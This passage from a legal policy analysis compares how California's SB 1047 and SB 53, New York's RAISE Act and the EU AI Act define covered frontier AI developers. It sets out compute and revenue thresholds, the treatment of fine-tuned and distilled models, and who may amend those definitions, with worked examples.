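The amendments removed both cost conditions and adopted the $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new test as identical to SB 53's. As in California, smaller frontier developers still have some duties.

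The AI Act has no training-cost or revenue test for deciding which models present systemic risk. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations therefore has the same duties as one of the largest companies, unless it successfully contests the presumption that its model presents systemic risk.

### Duties for a company's smaller models

An earlier version of SB 53, from July, went further than SB 1047 in one respect. A company that trained a single foundation model with more than 10^26 operations became a large developer. Its safety protocol then had to cover its foundation models in general and explain how the company excluded any that did not pose material catastrophic risks. This resembled the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described.

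In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill now excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. SB 53 still addresses smaller models in two ways. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller foundation models. Its whistleblower protections also cover warnings about catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models of any size.

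### Fine-tuners, buyers and copies

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who trains an existing model further is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads another company's model counts only its own operations toward that threshold.

The wording is not perfectly clear, because the definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning. This makes sense when one developer trains a model in several stages. But if a fine-tuner also had to count another developer's original run, anyone who spent $420 adapting a frontier model might become a frontier developer.

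This leaves a gap that SB 1047 also had. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, may be a frontier model, but neither company did enough of the training to be a frontier developer.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a different approach. Their indicative rule is that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. In the example, the second company used about 71 percent, so it would be responsible for the new version.

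SB 1047 briefly had a similar rule, set at 25 percent, which depended on original developers disclosing their training compute. The Commission instead set a fallback limit for fine-tuners who cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute. If that model presents systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The next table compares how much training a second company can do before the duties apply to it. The SB 1047 entry is for fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million.

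| Operations used to train the original | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 3.3 × 10^26 |

The European rule is close to SB 1047's for original models trained with just over 10^26 operations, but it is the most lenient of the three for the largest models. A company could add 3 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 10^27 without becoming its provider, the same weakness that California's abandoned ratio had.

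Under New York's original RAISE Act, a buyer that received full intellectual property rights to a model became the large developer, provided the seller kept none of those rights. SB 1047 would have left the duties with whoever trained the model. The amended RAISE Act dropped the transfer rule and, like SB 53, defines developers by training, but it requires a large frontier developer to renew a disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the amended definition as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models.

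The European definition of a provider would have settled two of SB 1047's hard cases. It includes companies that have a model developed for them and market it under their own name, such as a car maker that hires an engineering firm to train its model. It also includes public authorities, whereas SB 1047 covered only nongovernmental developers. New York's amended act keeps SB 1047's list of who counts as a "person", including a "group of persons acting in concert", and exempts colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. SB 53 doesn't define "person".

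None of the later laws has an equivalent of the "covered model derivative", so they avoid the misplaced $10 million in that definition, but they still have to deal with altered copies. In California and New York, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of its own frontier model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

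It is less clear whether a developer must report incidents with copies altered by strangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo, which allows a developer reporting such an incident to describe the limits of its knowledge. That suggests Hochul expected the original developer to file some of these reports. This reporting duty is far lighter than the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required.

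### Models distilled from larger ones

Of the American texts, only New York's original act had a rule for distillation. A model counted as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from an ordinary frontier model and the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The rule applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so it could have missed a model that learned one dangerous skill and little else.

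At $2 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 operations and costs $6 million, so that model could have qualified. Training one with 20 billion weights on the same data would have cost $2.4 million, too little to qualify.

The rule had a narrow reach because the developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million had no duties. If it never trained an ordinary frontier model, it would have needed to distill 17 models at that price to pass $100 million. The rule would mostly have covered small models from companies that had already trained large ones.

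Under New York's original RAISE Act, an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, and the $5 million figure applied only to distilled models. Law firms' summaries could obscure this distinction. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the act as covering developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total.

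The amendments deleted the distillation rule, so New York now treats a distilled model like any other and counts the operations used to train it. The AI Act has no distillation rule either, but its treatment of synthetic data can have a similar effect.

### Three cases under each law

The following cases use the same price of $2 per 10^18 operations and assume that each company offers its model in California, New York and the EU.

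In the first case, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and no affiliates spends $400 million training a new general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the second, a company spends $80 million fine-tuning someone else's model with 4 × 10^25 operations, after the original took just over 10^26 operations to train. In the third, a start-up spends $6 million training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens generated by another company's larger frontier model, and the two models are about equally capable.

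| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's new model | Covered, with full duties | Covered, with full duties | Covered, with lighter duties | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| Large fine-tune | Fine-tuner becomes a developer | Fine-tuner probably has no duties | Fine-tuner probably has no duties | Fine-tuner becomes the provider |
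| Distilled model | Not covered | A frontier model, but the start-up has no duties | Not covered | Depends on how the larger model wrote the text |

SB 1047 would have treated the start-up like any other developer that could afford a $400 million training run. Under SB 53's revenue test, the start-up does not need a risk framework until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, even if its new model is the most capable in the world.

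The fine-tuner in the second case did 40 percent as much training as the original developer. That exceeds the Commission's limit of a third and SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but is far below the 10^26 that one company must now reach to be covered in California and New York. Under the original RAISE Act, counting the original run would not have made the fine-tuner a large developer, because it had spent only $80 million itself.

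Whether the distilled model crosses the European threshold depends on the design of the larger model. If the larger model is dense and has a trillion weights, writing 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. Adding the 3 × 10^24 from training gives 2.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the larger model uses only 50 billion weights for each token, writing the same text takes 10^24 operations and the total is 4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission would then have to designate the distilled model individually before the systemic-risk rules applied to it.

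### Who can change the definitions

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds by regulation. SB 53's July text included a broader version of that power, which would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" starting in 2027. The compute threshold would have stayed in force until the first regulation, much like the fallback in SB 1047. But if the Attorney General found that poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could not have extended the definition to them and would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature.

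The Legislature had removed the power by September, another change that the committee attributed to opposition concerns. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new statute to adopt them.

The instructions for this review improve on SB 1047's in some ways. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release whether the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 1047's instructions mentioned none of these. The department must also align the definitions with any federal definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

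The goal of the updates has changed too. The agency under SB 1047 would have had to define covered models as those that posed a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53's definition is meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs reach 10^28 operations, the department could recommend a higher threshold because a 10^26 model would no longer be at the frontier, even if such a model is still dangerous.

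The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on all three definitions until June 2026. In August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, listed no filed report. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

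New York's rules for updating are looser. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the act. The office can make rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but the text does not expressly allow it to change the thresholds. The European Commission has the strongest power of the three. It can amend the 10^25 threshold to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, whereas SB 1047's agency could have changed only the two operation counts.

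California may soon widen its law. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which would have updated SB 1047's thresholds. They include baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout training and release, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement gives no new compute or revenue threshold. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, some duties would apply well below 10^26 operations, to developers that SB 1047 would have exempted.
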